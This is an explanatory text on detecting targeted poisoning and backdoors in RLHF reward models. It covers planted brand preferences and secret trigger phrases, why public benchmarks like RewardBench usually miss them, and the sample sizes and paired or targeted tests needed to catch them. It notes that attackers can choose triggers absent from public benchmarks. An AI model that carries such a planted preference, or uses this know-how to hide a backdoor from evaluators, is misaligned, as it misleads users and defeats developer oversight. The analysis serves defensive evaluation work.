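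In some of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, most of the overall fall in accuracy came from spillover, the added errors outside the target group. In the attack on a large image classifier, the five worst-hit groups lost an average of 62 points of accuracy, and the error rate elsewhere rose by 1.3 points. Each group was roughly 1 per cent of the data, so the target group contributed about 0.6 points to the overall fall and spillover about 1.3, though some of the 1.3 may be ordinary variation between training runs.

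A developer can't count on spillover to reveal an attack. In the bonus model, spillover extends the bonus to related features, such as praise for any brand. If those features are more common in good answers than in bad ones, the overall score could even rise. Spillover also depends on the attacker's skill. In the *SAFER* experiments, a cruder way of choosing which labels to flip lowered accuracy on both safety and ordinary chat. The more precise method left chat accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned model at some poisoning rates.

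Damage can also spread widely in the trained language model with little effect on the reward model's benchmark score. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) planted preference pairs that favoured answers mentioning a target company or group, such as Coca-Cola, in a positive or negative tone. They also added some of these answers to the language model's fine-tuning data. The reward models' accuracy on clean pairs hardly changed, but after three rounds of best-of-N training, some of the language models mentioned the target in almost every answer, even when the prompt was unrelated to it.

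The bonus model likely explains this. The reward model favoured these mentions whatever the prompt was about, but few of the clean test pairs would have contained one, so q was close to zero. Whether an item belongs to the slice depends on its answers as well as its topic, and optimisation can lead a language model to write kinds of answers that the benchmark doesn't contain.

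## How many benchmark items touch the attacker's target

The overall score falls by q × d, so even a complete reversal of a reward model's preferences about Brellis does not change the score on a benchmark in which Brellis never appears. The chance that a benchmark omits the target depends on what its builders choose to include and on how common the target is in the material they draw from.

### What the benchmarks contain

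RewardBench has 2,985 items: 358 in Chat, 456 in Chat Hard (trick questions and answers with subtle differences), 740 in Safety and 1,431 in Reasoning. The Reasoning items are 447 mathematics problems and 984 programming exercises, in which the bad answer is code with a bug. These items make up nearly half the benchmark and don't help detect a corrupted preference about kettles.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items: 475 in Factuality, 160 in Precise Instruction Following, 183 in Math, 450 in Safety, 495 in Focus (staying on topic) and 102 in Ties (questions with several equally good answers). About 70 per cent of the prompts are questions that real users asked a chatbot. Most of these come from WildChat, which offers free access to a chatbot in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Malik and colleagues began with around 3,000 prompts and removed more than a third through checking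 and filtering.

Researchers still rely on these benchmarks. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran its main experiments on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Newer benchmarks don't necessarily have more distinct questions. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether reward models can adapt to different users' tastes. Its 13,164 prompts are 12 variations on each of 1,097 questions, so the extra prompts don't help if none of those questions is about kettles.

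PPE, from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), is probably the largest benchmark in common use. Its main part has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. A second part has 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts from standard tests of subjects such as mathematics and coding. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses PPE and four other benchmarks, including RM-Bench (1,327 prompts) and JudgeBench (620 pairs).

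A developer who runs several benchmarks gains less coverage than their combined size suggests. Malik and colleagues point out that RM-Bench and two other benchmarks reuse RewardBench's prompts and change the style, wording or language. A topic missing from RewardBench is therefore likely to be missing from those too. Specialised benchmarks can help if the developer already suspects that a particular field was targeted. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) measures accuracy on pairs of answers to legal questions, so the slice share of a corruption targeting legal advice would be far larger there than on a general benchmark.

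### What one item is worth

The number of relevant items determines q only if every item has the same weight, which isn't true of either version of RewardBench. Because RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, one Precise Instruction Following item is worth 100/(6 × 160), or 0.104 points, and one Focus item is worth 100/(6 × 495), or 0.034 points.

In the original RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, each of the four main sections makes up two-ninths of the final score. Within the Reasoning section, mathematics and code count equally. The remaining ninth comes from a fifth section, Prior Sets, which contains about 17,000 comparisons from older preference datasets.

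| Benchmark | Domain | Items | Points per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat | 358 | 0.062 |
| RewardBench | Chat Hard | 456 | 0.049 |
| RewardBench | Safety | 740 | 0.030 |
| RewardBench | Reasoning: mathematics | 447 | 0.025 |
| RewardBench | Reasoning: code | 984 | 0.011 |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality | 475 | 0.035 |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 0.104 |
| RewardBench 2 | Math | 183 | 0.091 |
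| RewardBench 2 | Safety | 450 | 0.037 |
| RewardBench 2 | Focus | 495 | 0.034 |
| RewardBench 2 | Ties | 102 | 0.163 |

The figure for Ties is only a rough average, because that domain's score depends partly on the size of the margins.

In the earlier example with ten Brellis comparisons, losing eight of them lowered the overall score by 0.27 points when all 2,985 items counted equally. With RewardBench's actual weights, the same eight losses would lower it by 0.50 points if they were all in Chat. On RewardBench 2, eight losses would lower the overall score by 0.83 points if they were in Precise Instruction Following and by 0.27 if they were in Focus. Unequal weights also increase the standard error, so heavier items don't necessarily make corruption easier to detect.

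Prior Sets shows that a benchmark can cover a topic even though errors on that topic barely change its score. Its 17,000 items are far more likely to include a rare brand than the 2,985 main items. But 9,000 of them are comparisons of summaries, each worth 0.0003 points, so getting a hundred of these wrong would lower the final score by 0.03 points.

Using only part of a benchmark can also change how much each item counts. Yue and colleagues set aside 100 items per domain of RewardBench 2 to develop their method and left out the Ties domain. This left 60 test items in Precise Instruction Following, each worth a third of a percentage point in the five-domain average.

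### Refusals

RewardBench has good coverage of a target as broad as refusing dangerous requests, at least when the attacker wants the reward model to favour any answer that complies. The right answer is to refuse in 490 of the Safety section's 740 items, and to help in the other 250, where the question only sounds dangerous. With an unlimited bonus for complying, the model would get all 490 wrong and all 250 right, for a Safety accuracy of 34 per cent. The 2024 leader scored 92.2 on this section, so its overall score would fall by 13 points.

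The effect on RewardBench 2 would be even larger. Every Safety item there has one correct answer, a refusal, and three incorrect answers that comply, so the same bonus would reduce Safety accuracy to zero. For the top model in Malik and colleagues' results, which scored 96.7 on Safety, the overall score would fall by 16 points, enough for any developer to notice without a statistical test.

Suppose instead that the attacker wants a reward model that favours refusals, and so trains an assistant to turn down reasonable requests. On RewardBench, the leader's Safety accuracy would fall to 66 per cent and its overall score would drop by about 6 points. On RewardBench 2, all 450 Safety items are on the attacker's subject, but a refusal is the right answer to every one, so its Safety score would rise to 100. If the answers in the other domains contain no refusals, the corruption would slightly improve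 the overall score.

Other benchmarks test refusals much less. Frick and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove potentially harmful conversations from PPE, so its 16,038 pairs probably contain few dangerous requests. Zhou and Li's benchmark has a Safety domain, but they chose harmless questions for it and deleted samples with standard refusal phrases. If every answer complies, a bonus or penalty for complying shifts all the scores equally and leaves accuracy unchanged.

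Even if a benchmark covers refusals well, an attacker can pick a narrower target. One RewardBench 2 prompt is a request for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response is to refuse. A corruption that affected refusals only on that subject might change the result for only this item, which would lower the score by 0.037 points.

### A named brand

Nobody builds a general benchmark around kettle brands, so whether Brellis appears is mostly a matter of luck. Let p be the share of prompts in some large pool that involve the brand, and suppose the builders draw n prompts from it at random. Each draw misses the brand with probability 1 − p, so the chance that the whole benchmark misses it is

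$$P(\text{no relevant item})=(1-p)^n$$

For a brand that comes up in 1 of every 10,000 prompts, the chance that no benchmark item mentions it is about 74 per cent with RewardBench's 2,985 items and 83 per cent with RewardBench 2's 1,865. The table gives the same calculation for other benchmark sizes and shares of prompts.

| Share of prompts | 1,097 items (RMGAP) | 1,865 items (RewardBench 2) | 2,985 items (RewardBench) | 16,038 items (PPE) |
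|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 15% | 5% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 83% | 74% | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 98% | 97% | 85% |

These chances put a ceiling on power. If the benchmark has no relevant item, the test raises an alarm only at its false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If it has at least one, the best conceivable test always raises an alarm. Averaged over the luck of the draw, power can therefore be no higher than

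$$1-0.95\,(1-p)^n$$

For the 1-in-10,000 brand, power is at most 21 per cent on a benchmark the size of RewardBench 2, 30 per cent on one the size of RewardBench and 81 per cent on one the size of PPE. Real power would be well below these limits, since losing a single item is rarely enough to trigger an alarm.

The calculation also overstates the benchmarks' coverage, because it treats every item as a possible question about kettles. If only RewardBench's 814 Chat and Chat Hard items could be about kettles, the chance that it contains no kettle question rises from 74 to 92 per cent. Even a benchmark with four kettle questions may have no item in the slice, because the answers also have to differ in whether they praise Brellis.

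It is hard to establish how common real brands are, and the best public evidence is on topics. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (Zhang, Kim and Deng, 2025) used a language model to sort 182,330 WildChat conversations into 455 subtopics. Programming had 17,413 conversations (nearly 1 in 10), infectious diseases and vaccines had 385 (about 1 in 470), and immigration and border control had 51 (about 1 in 3,600). A random sample of 1,865 conversations would contain about four on infectious diseases and vaccines, but there is a 59 per cent chance that it would contain none on immigration and border control.

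A company is a narrower target than a topic. Pfizer was one of the six targets in Baumgärtner and colleagues' poisoning experiments. If a tenth of the conversations about infectious diseases and vaccines mentioned Pfizer, and no others did, the sample of 1,865 would contain no mention of it 67 per cent of the time. The tenth is a guess, because counts for individual companies are hard to find for chat logs and preference benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also grouped keywords into 14,482 categories, including Pokémon, but they present these as a word cloud, which doesn't give exact counts.

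Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WildHallucinations*, came closer to what a developer would need. They extracted 7,917 named entities from WildChat, including the Peugeot 508 and Mother Energy Drink, to test whether language models make up facts about them. They judged each name's rarity by the probability a language model assigned to it, rather than by counting its appearances. About half of the entities had no Wikipedia page, so people do ask chatbots about obscure things, though any particular one may rarely come up.

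WildChat may not be a good guide to a given company's customers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that heavy users dominate the dataset, although it is probably the best public one of its kind. Zhang and colleagues increased this bias by keeping only users with at least ten interactions. A large share of the conversations are about fiction, whereas a shop's assistant would presumably get more questions about kettles and fewer requests for fan fiction. A company with its own logs could count mentions of its suppliers and their competitors directly.

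### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the company searches all 1,865 items for kettles and finds none. Then q is zero for Brellis, and the benchmark score contains no information about the attack. The company might still hope that a subject absent from so many prompts is too rare to matter.

The rule of three shows how far that hope is justified. It gives the largest share p that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing, where "reasonably" means a chance of at least 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

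$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,865 items, the upper limit is 0.16 per cent, or about 1 prompt in 620. An assistant that answers a million prompts could receive 1,600 questions about kettles, and a benchmark drawn from the same prompts could still contain none. With 16,038 items, the limit falls to about 190 questions per million prompts. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, the company would need to search 30,000 random prompts without finding one about kettles.

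The limit applies only if the benchmark is a random sample of what the assistant's users ask. RewardBench clearly isn't, since it includes 984 programming exercises, and the prompts in RewardBench 2 were also selected for particular domains. The limit also covers only questions about kettles, not praise for Brellis, which can spread to unrelated answers after training, as Baumgärtner and colleagues found with their targets.

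### A secret trigger

A larger benchmark is more likely to include an item that mentions a targeted brand. A trigger phrase such as "harbour lights" is different because the attacker chooses it. RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and PPE are all public, so the attacker can search them and pick a phrase that none of them contains. The formula (1 − p)^n doesn't apply to a phrase chosen this way, because its absence isn't due to chance.

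With q at zero and no side effects, the corrupted model ranks every pair of answers as it would have done without the backdoor. Its score still varies with the choice of items and the randomness of training, but in exactly the same way as an honest model's score. The chance of an alarm is therefore the same for both:

$$\text{power}=P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{backdoor})=P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{no backdoor})=5\%$$

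This holds for any number of items without the trigger. A test on a million of them would measure ordinary accuracy very precisely but would still flag the backdoored model 5 per cent of the time, as often as a clean one. A paired comparison doesn't help either, because it counts disagreements and the backdoor causes none on these items.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that an attacker who controls both the training data and the test data can make the benchmark score misleading.

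In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence of how clean real backdoors are. They trained 22 language models directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In 3 per cent of the pairs, they added a trigger to the prompt and a mention of Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration to the preferred answer. When the trigger was present, one model with 14 billion parameters mentioned the target 82 percentage points more often than a clean model, averaged over the four targets. Without the trigger, the average difference was 0.7 points.

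Most of the other models also stayed within 2 points of their clean versions when the trigger was absent. The largest exception was a 16-point difference in a 13-billion-parameter model with Starbucks as the target. A backdoor can therefore affect responses to ordinary prompts, and a developer who happened to count mentions of Starbucks would have noticed this one. Preference accuracy still might not have changed unless the benchmark had answers that mentioned Starbucks.

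Fu and colleagues' trigger was the sentence "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt. People often write this, so a benchmark of real conversations could well contain it, and q might not be exactly zero. They also found that the backdoor sometimes responded to triggers that weren't in the poisoned data, so a developer might activate it without knowing the exact phrase. But a relevant item needs the brand as well as the trigger, and if the two are independent, the share of items with both is the product of two small numbers. If 1 prompt in 1,000 ended with the trigger and 1 item in 1,000 had an answer pair that differed in its praise of Brellis, a benchmark would need a million items to contain one relevant comparison on average.

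## The number of test items a detectable drop would need

A planted preference for Brellis can lower the score on a benchmark that includes some Brellis comparisons, but the score also varies by chance. In the earlier example, the corrupted reward model loses eight of the ten Brellis items, which lowers its score by 0.27 percentage points on 2,985 equally weighted items. The company can calculate in advance whether a drop of that size would be distinguishable from chance variation.

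### From a standard error to a sample size

A company may have only the overall scores of its old and new reward models. If both models are right about 90 per cent of the time on 2,985 test items, each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/2,985), or 0.55 percentage points. If the scores are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 0.78 points.

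The test raises an alarm when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors, or 1.52 points. A true drop of 1.52 points would trigger it only half the time, because chance pushes the measured drop below the true one as often as above it. For 80 per cent power, the true drop must exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard errors, or 0.65 points, so the minimum detectable drop is about 2.2 points.

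More generally, let n be the number of items, V the variance of a single item's contribution to the difference, and δ the minimum detectable drop. Then

$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n=\frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where 7.85 is the square of the sum in brackets, before rounding. In this example V is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. Because δ is squared, detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many items.

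Miller derives the same formula and applies it to two models whose score difference on a question has a variance of 1/9. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03², or 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. This is reasonable advice for comparing models in general, but a corruption with a slice drop of 0.8 causes a 3-point fall only if the slice makes up 3.75 per cent of the benchmark, or 36 of the 969 questions, and few brands appear that often.

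If accuracy on the slice dropped by the same amount, the company's 2,985-item test set would need about 81 slice items for overall accuracy to fall by 2.2 points, the minimum detectable drop. With only ten slice items, the test raises an alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a clean model. Power declines gradually below the minimum detectable drop, so a fall of 1.1 points would still trigger an alarm about 29 per cent of the time.

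Scoring each test item several times would not add power here, because a reward model gives a fixed pair of answers essentially the same scores every time. Miller describes repeated sampling as a way to gain power without writing more questions when testing language models. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and averaging the scores of several answers removes some of that noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to under 8.

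A one-sided test, which can detect only a fall in accuracy, would need about 21 per cent fewer items than a two-sided test. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a one-sided test for checking whether a more efficient way of running a language model has damaged it. For targeted corruption, the two-sided test is safer because a planted preference can also raise accuracy.

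### Comparing the two models item by item

The company can detect a drop with fewer items if it has kept the old model's result on each one. Each item scores +1 if the old model got it right and the new one got it wrong, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. The average score is the fall in accuracy. Kübler and colleagues show that the variance of the scores is the share of items whose result changed, in either direction, minus the square of the average.

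Some of those flips come from churn, the share of items on which two reward models trained by the same recipe disagree about which answer wins. The corruption adds a further share of q × d, all of them losses. If ordinary churn favours neither direction and the two kinds of flip don't overlap, the variance is

$$V=\text{churn}+qd-(qd)^2$$

Two models with independent errors, each right 90 per cent of the time, would disagree on 18 per cent of items, so the unpaired test in effect assumes a churn of 18 per cent. If the true churn is lower, a paired comparison can detect a smaller drop. At 10 per cent churn, the minimum detectable drop on 2,985 items is about 1.8 points, which requires 66 slice items instead of the 81 needed for the unpaired test. With no churn, the minimum would be 0.26 points, which requires about ten slice items.

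The table gives the number of benchmark items needed to detect a slice drop of 0.8 with 80 per cent power. It assumes 90 per cent accuracy, independent and equally weighted items, and no change outside the slice apart from churn.

| Slice share (q) | Overall drop | Unpaired | Paired, 10% churn | Paired, no churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08 points | 2,200,000 | 1,240,000 | 9,800 |
| 1% | 0.8 points | 22,000 | 13,200 | 970 |
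| 5% | 4 points | 880 | 680 | 190 |

When churn dominates the variance, the number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the slice share, so a slice a tenth as large needs nearly 100 times as many items, compared with ten times as many without churn. The unpaired column uses the old accuracy for both models. Allowing for the new model's lower accuracy would raise the column's last entry from 880 to about 1,030 but would hardly change the others.

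Adding items is therefore more practical for detecting corruption with a broad target than with a narrow one. A benchmark the size of RewardBench can detect a 5 per cent slice in every column of the table, but it can detect a 1 per cent slice only if there is almost no churn. Even a very large test would probably miss a 0.1 per cent slice. Card and colleagues estimated that the largest test they examined, with 390,965 items, could reliably detect a gain of no less than 0.11 points over the best existing model. The corruption in the table's first row lowers the score by 0.08 points.

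A more accurate reward model would reduce the number of items needed, because scores near 100 per cent vary less. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, write that detecting an improvement from 98 to 98.1 per cent takes two orders of magnitude more data than detecting one from 80 to 81. Their figure holds if the variance stays the same, since a difference a tenth as large then takes 100 times as many items. But in the unpaired formula the variance is much smaller at 98 per cent, so the increase is only about twelvefold. For a reward model that is right 98 per cent of the time, the unpaired requirement for a 0.1 per cent slice falls from 2.2 million items to about 480,000, still far more than any benchmark in common use contains.

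To use the paired formula, the company needs to estimate churn before it decides how many items to write, and a small trial could provide that estimate. Card and colleagues found that, among models submitted to a reading-comprehension benchmark, the rate at which two models agreed on the validation questions almost perfectly predicted their agreement on the test questions (correlation 0.99). They recommend simulating the planned comparison thousands of times with the estimated agreement and the drop of interest, and counting how often the test detects the drop. They advise against calculating power afterwards from the observed difference. A company that saw no change would then be treating that noisy result as the true effect.

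### Eight losses with and without churn

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, weighs the losses against the gains. Let L be the number of items that went from a win to a loss and G the number that went from a loss to a win. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(L-G)^2}{L+G}$$

If neither model is better, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 per cent level. With few flips, statisticians use an exact version of the test that treats each flip as a coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), for example, uses it to compare a Yiddish language model with a general one.

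Suppose the corruption makes the reward model get eight test items wrong that it used to get right, and no other results change. If the old and new models were equally accurate, each changed item would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the chance of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008. The company therefore has strong evidence that the new model is worse. With five losses the probability would be 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

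With 10 per cent churn, retraining flips about 298 of the 2,985 items, typically 149 losses and 149 gains. The corruption raises the losses to 157, and the exact test gives a p-value of 0.69 for this split. A significant result would require about 34 more losses than gains. With eight corrupted items, that happens about 7 per cent of the time.

The reward model still gets the eight items wrong, but the company can't tell them apart from the others that flipped. It could read all 306 flipped items and look for a pattern, which might work if eight of them were about kettles. If it checked only the overall accuracy, it would see nothing unusual.

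Kübler and colleagues provide a real example of how much the direction of the flips matters. They ran an eight-billion-parameter language model at reduced numerical precision in two ways and compared each version with the original on 25,282 questions. Both versions flipped around 9 per cent of the results. In one, losses and gains almost balanced, and the test found no evidence of damage. In the other, losses exceeded gains by about 200, and the p-value was 0.00002. Accuracy in that second version fell by only 0.79 points, which a developer could easily have dismissed.

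Lower churn can also make a smaller difference more convincing than a larger one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) examined two ways to improve AI systems that answer questions about videos. Changing which frames the system saw raised accuracy by 3.5 points in one comparison, and giving it extra evidence raised accuracy by 3.0 points in another. At the same sample size, the 3.0-point gain was more informative because the systems in that comparison disagreed on only 2.5 to 7.5 per cent of questions.

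If the company finds no significant difference, it should report the smallest drop it could have detected. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving no verdict at all when an experiment was too weak to detect a difference that would have changed the decision. By that standard, the company shouldn't use the usual check of overall accuracy to reach a verdict on Brellis.

### Related items and unequal weights

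The figures so far assume that each item is a separate piece of evidence. Many benchmarks instead reuse a prompt with different wording, styles or languages, and a reward model that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong too. If each prompt has m versions and ρ is the correlation between their results, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

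RMGAP has 12 versions of each question, so a ρ of 0.5 would give a design effect of 6.5, and its 13,164 prompts would provide about as much information as 2,000 independent items. The true correlation could be well above or below 0.5, and a developer would have to measure it.

The design effect can be large when the same items are measured many times. *AMEL* (2026), an experiment on how earlier messages in a conversation affect language models' judgements, collected 8,387 measurements on 63 items. The correlation within an item was only 0.066, but with so many measurements per item the design effect was nearly ten, making the data equivalent to about 870 independent measurements. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), each language model attempted 36 programming tasks 13 times under each of two conditions. The design effect for the 468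 paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At 12.4, they were equivalent to about 38 independent differences, barely more than the number of tasks.

A test translated into several languages is probably the closest case to the multilingual versions of RewardBench. Miller examined a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages and found that the correct standard error was 1.9 times what the usual formula gives. To reach the precision that formula implies, the test would need about 3.5 times as many items.

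Related items can also produce false alarms. If the eight losses were eight rewordings of one kettle question, they would amount to closer to one independent observation than eight, and the p-value of 0.008 would be far too small. A developer can avoid this by treating all versions of a prompt as a single unit.

Unequal weights widen the error as well. With RewardBench 2's equal domain weights, the standard error of the overall score is

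$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}$$

where p is the accuracy in a domain and n its number of items. The top model in the results of Malik and colleagues scored 84.6 in Factuality, 66.3 in Precise Instruction Following, 77.6 in Math, 96.7 in Safety, 98.4 in Focus and 81.2 in Ties. The formula gives a standard error of 1.1 points, if one treats each Ties item as simply right or wrong. If every item had the same weight, the standard error would be 0.7 points. About two-thirds of the variance comes from Precise Instruction Following and Ties, which together have only 262 of the 1,865 items.

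For an unpaired comparison of two such models, the minimum detectable drop is 4.3 points. The new model would have to lose nearly 130 items in Focus to lower the overall score that far. A developer who looked at the Focus score alone could detect a loss of only about 15 items, or 20 after correcting for checking all six domains.

Kübler and colleagues compared these two approaches in simulations. One test pooled the flips from all tasks. The other found the task with the most significant drop and calculated how often chance would produce a drop that extreme. The pooled test had more power when every task had got slightly worse, and the second test had more power when only one had, as happens when an attacker has a narrow target. However, a domain such as Focus is still far broader than a target such as kettles.

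### A test aimed at a known slice

People who hold the measurement view say that a company that suspects Brellis should measure accuracy only on Brellis items. The slice share is then 1, which removes the main cause of the very large sample sizes.

Say the corruption lowers accuracy within the slice from 90 to 60 per cent. The two models now have quite different variances, so V is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.33, and

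$$n=\frac{7.85\times0.33}{0.3^2}\approx29$$

About 29 Brellis items per model would be enough to detect the drop, and both models can be scored on the same items. If Brellis made up 0.1 per cent of a general benchmark, the same corruption would lower the overall score by 0.03 percentage points, and an unpaired test would need 15.7 million items to detect it.

Writing the items also lets the company control which answer contains the praise. If the worse answer always contains it, the bonus can cause losses but no gains. To detect an attack against Brellis, perhaps by a competitor, the company would need a matching set with the praise in the better answer.

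Pairing matters less here than for the overall score because the drop is much larger than the churn. With 10 per cent churn in the slice, the paired formula gives 27 items, compared with 29 without pairing.

The normal approximation behind the formula is less reliable with so few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars based on this approximation are usually far too narrow for small benchmarks, and they recommend other methods below a few hundred items. For the unpaired comparison, a standard correction that brings the formula closer to an exact test raises the requirement from 29 items to about 38. For a paired comparison without churn, the formula gives 18 items, but the exact McNemar test needs 25.

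The approximation fails for larger drops. If accuracy in the slice fell from 90 to 10 per cent, the formula would give a sample size of three. Three items are too few for a significant result, because even three losses out of three give a p-value of 0.25. The exact test needs at least six one-way losses to reach significance, and nine items are needed for at least 80 per cent power.

The approximation is more accurate in the table of benchmark sizes. It is least accurate in the column without churn, where only about eight flips are expected, but the exact power at 9,800 items is still 79 per cent. At the 5 per cent slice share, an exact test would need about 200 items instead of 190.

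Ten Brellis items are enough if the company knows to test them separately. If the corruption flips each with a probability of 0.8 and there is no churn, the exact test has 97 per cent power. With ordinary churn, the company might see eight losses and one gain, which is still significant (p = 0.04). If the company instead tested overall accuracy on these ten and the other 2,975 items together, the result would be significant about 7 per cent of the time.

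Developers who test small slices can set a minimum sample size. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, reports any slice with fewer than 25 pairs as an insufficient sample. With only six flips, the test has 80 per cent power only if at least 96 per cent of flips would go the same way in the long run. A three-to-one imbalance takes about 30 flips to detect. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do, uses 45 items per comparison. Its minimum detectable effect is 18.5 points if ten items flip and 42.4 points if all 45 do. Tests of this size could find a strong planted preference but would often miss a mild one.

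### The cost of not knowing the slice

The company may have no reason to suspect kettles. It could draw up a list of 1,000 candidate targets, such as companies, politicians, medicines and dangerous subjects, and write a small test for each. At the usual 5 per cent false-alarm rate, about 50 of those tests would raise an alarm on a clean model. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 per cent, the Bonferroni correction divides the allowed rate by the number of tests, which makes it 0.005 per cent for each. The threshold rises from 1.96 to 4.06 standard errors, and the requirement becomes

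$$n=\frac{(4.06+0.84)^2\times0.33}{0.3^2}\approx88$$

Each slice now needs about 88 items, or 88,000 in all. The correction for small samples would raise the total to roughly 104,000. Writing that many items would be a lot of work, but the total is still less than 1 per cent of the 15.7 million needed to detect the same drop in a 0.1 per cent slice from the overall score.

Most of the work comes from having to write a separate test for every candidate, and the correction itself adds fairly little by comparison. Going from one candidate to 1,000 triples the number of items per slice, and going to a million would raise it only to about 145. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, had a similar result. Correcting for 666 pairwise comparisons raised the smallest effect it could detect with 100 observations from 0.28 to 0.48 standard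 deviations, equivalent to tripling the sample size.

Searching in two rounds would roughly halve the number of items. In the first round, the company tests each slice with 39 items at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, which gives 90 per cent power. This flags about 50 clean slices, plus the corrupted one if the test detects it. The company then writes 77 new items for each flagged slice and applies the correction for about 51 tests. The two rounds use about 43,000 items in total, and the overall power is still about 80 per cent.

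Scoring 88,000 pairs would take only a few hours at the speed Malik and colleagues report for an eight-billion-parameter reward model. Writing the pairs is harder because each needs one answer that is reliably better than the other. A language model could write most of them, but mistakes in its answers would reduce accuracy for both reward models and make a drop harder to see.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search of this kind to test language models that decide on job, loan and university applications. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes attributes, typically 30 to 190, that might affect the decision. It then writes two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and McNemar's test checks whether the decision changes more often in one direction. The final tests used between 766 and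 2,500 pairs. The search found 52 effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, including one model's preference for job applicants who spoke Spanish, which earlier manual studies had not covered. Stopping early when an attribute was clearly significant or clearly unlikely to become so cut the cost by about a third.

Their results also show the value of pairing. For 17 of the 52 effects, McNemar's test was significant but the reported confidence interval includes zero. The intervals are wider than necessary because they were calculated as if the two versions of an application were independent samples.

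The same approach could work on a reward model. The company would take an answer about kettles, make copies that each praise either Brellis or one of several competitors, and check whether the Brellis copy scores higher more often than it should. This compares answers within a single reward model, so it needs no old model and avoids churn. But somebody or something must put Brellis on the list of things to test. A language model that reads shopping questions might well propose brand names as a category, and the company could then test each brand it sells. The language model would be much less likely to propose "harbour lights", and no list of practical length could cover every possible trigger phrase.

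The measurement view is therefore right that a better test can find a narrow preference with a manageable number of items. Most of the improvement comes from choosing items that target the suspected preference, though, and a paired test on the overall score does little by itself. Targeted tests work best when the company can guess the attacker's motives, as with a supplier that has a product to sell.

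### Reward margins instead of wins

Recording a comparison only as a win or a loss rounds the margin between the two scores, which loses information. Miller gives the example of a true/false test where the model's probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Rounding each probability to right or wrong triples the variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. Kübler and colleagues likewise recommend against turning graded scores into wins and losses. They propose a test that randomly swaps the two models' scores on each item to see how large a difference chance would produce.

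Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) calculated paired minimum detectable effects for 35 medical benchmarks, which ranged from 0.7 to 9.2 points. The smallest were mostly on open-ended tasks, such as writing summaries, that a panel of language models graded on a scale, while the largest were on tasks with right or wrong answers. Differences in the number of items or in how widely the scores vary may explain part of this range.

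Using margins instead of wins could greatly reduce the number of items an aimed test needs. In a hypothetical slice, margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and 90 per cent of them are positive. Retraining on clean data changes each margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. A planted bonus of 1 for the worse answer lowers accuracy from 90 to 78 per cent. Under these assumptions, a paired test on wins needs about 70 items to detect the bonus, while a test on the average margin needs about ten, because the bonus reduces every margin but flips only about one item in eight. A test on margins would also detect a bonus too small to flip any item.

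Averaging margins over the whole benchmark helps much less. With a slice share of 0.1 per cent, the same amount of retraining noise and the praise always in the worse answer, detecting a bonus of 2 takes about 2 million items, and detecting a bonus of 5 takes about 320,000. The figure for a bonus of 2 is worse than the 1.24 million items needed when counting wins at 10 per cent churn, though that comparison depends heavily on the assumed noise. The average margin shifts by the slice share q times the bonus, so the number of items needed still grows with the inverse square of q.

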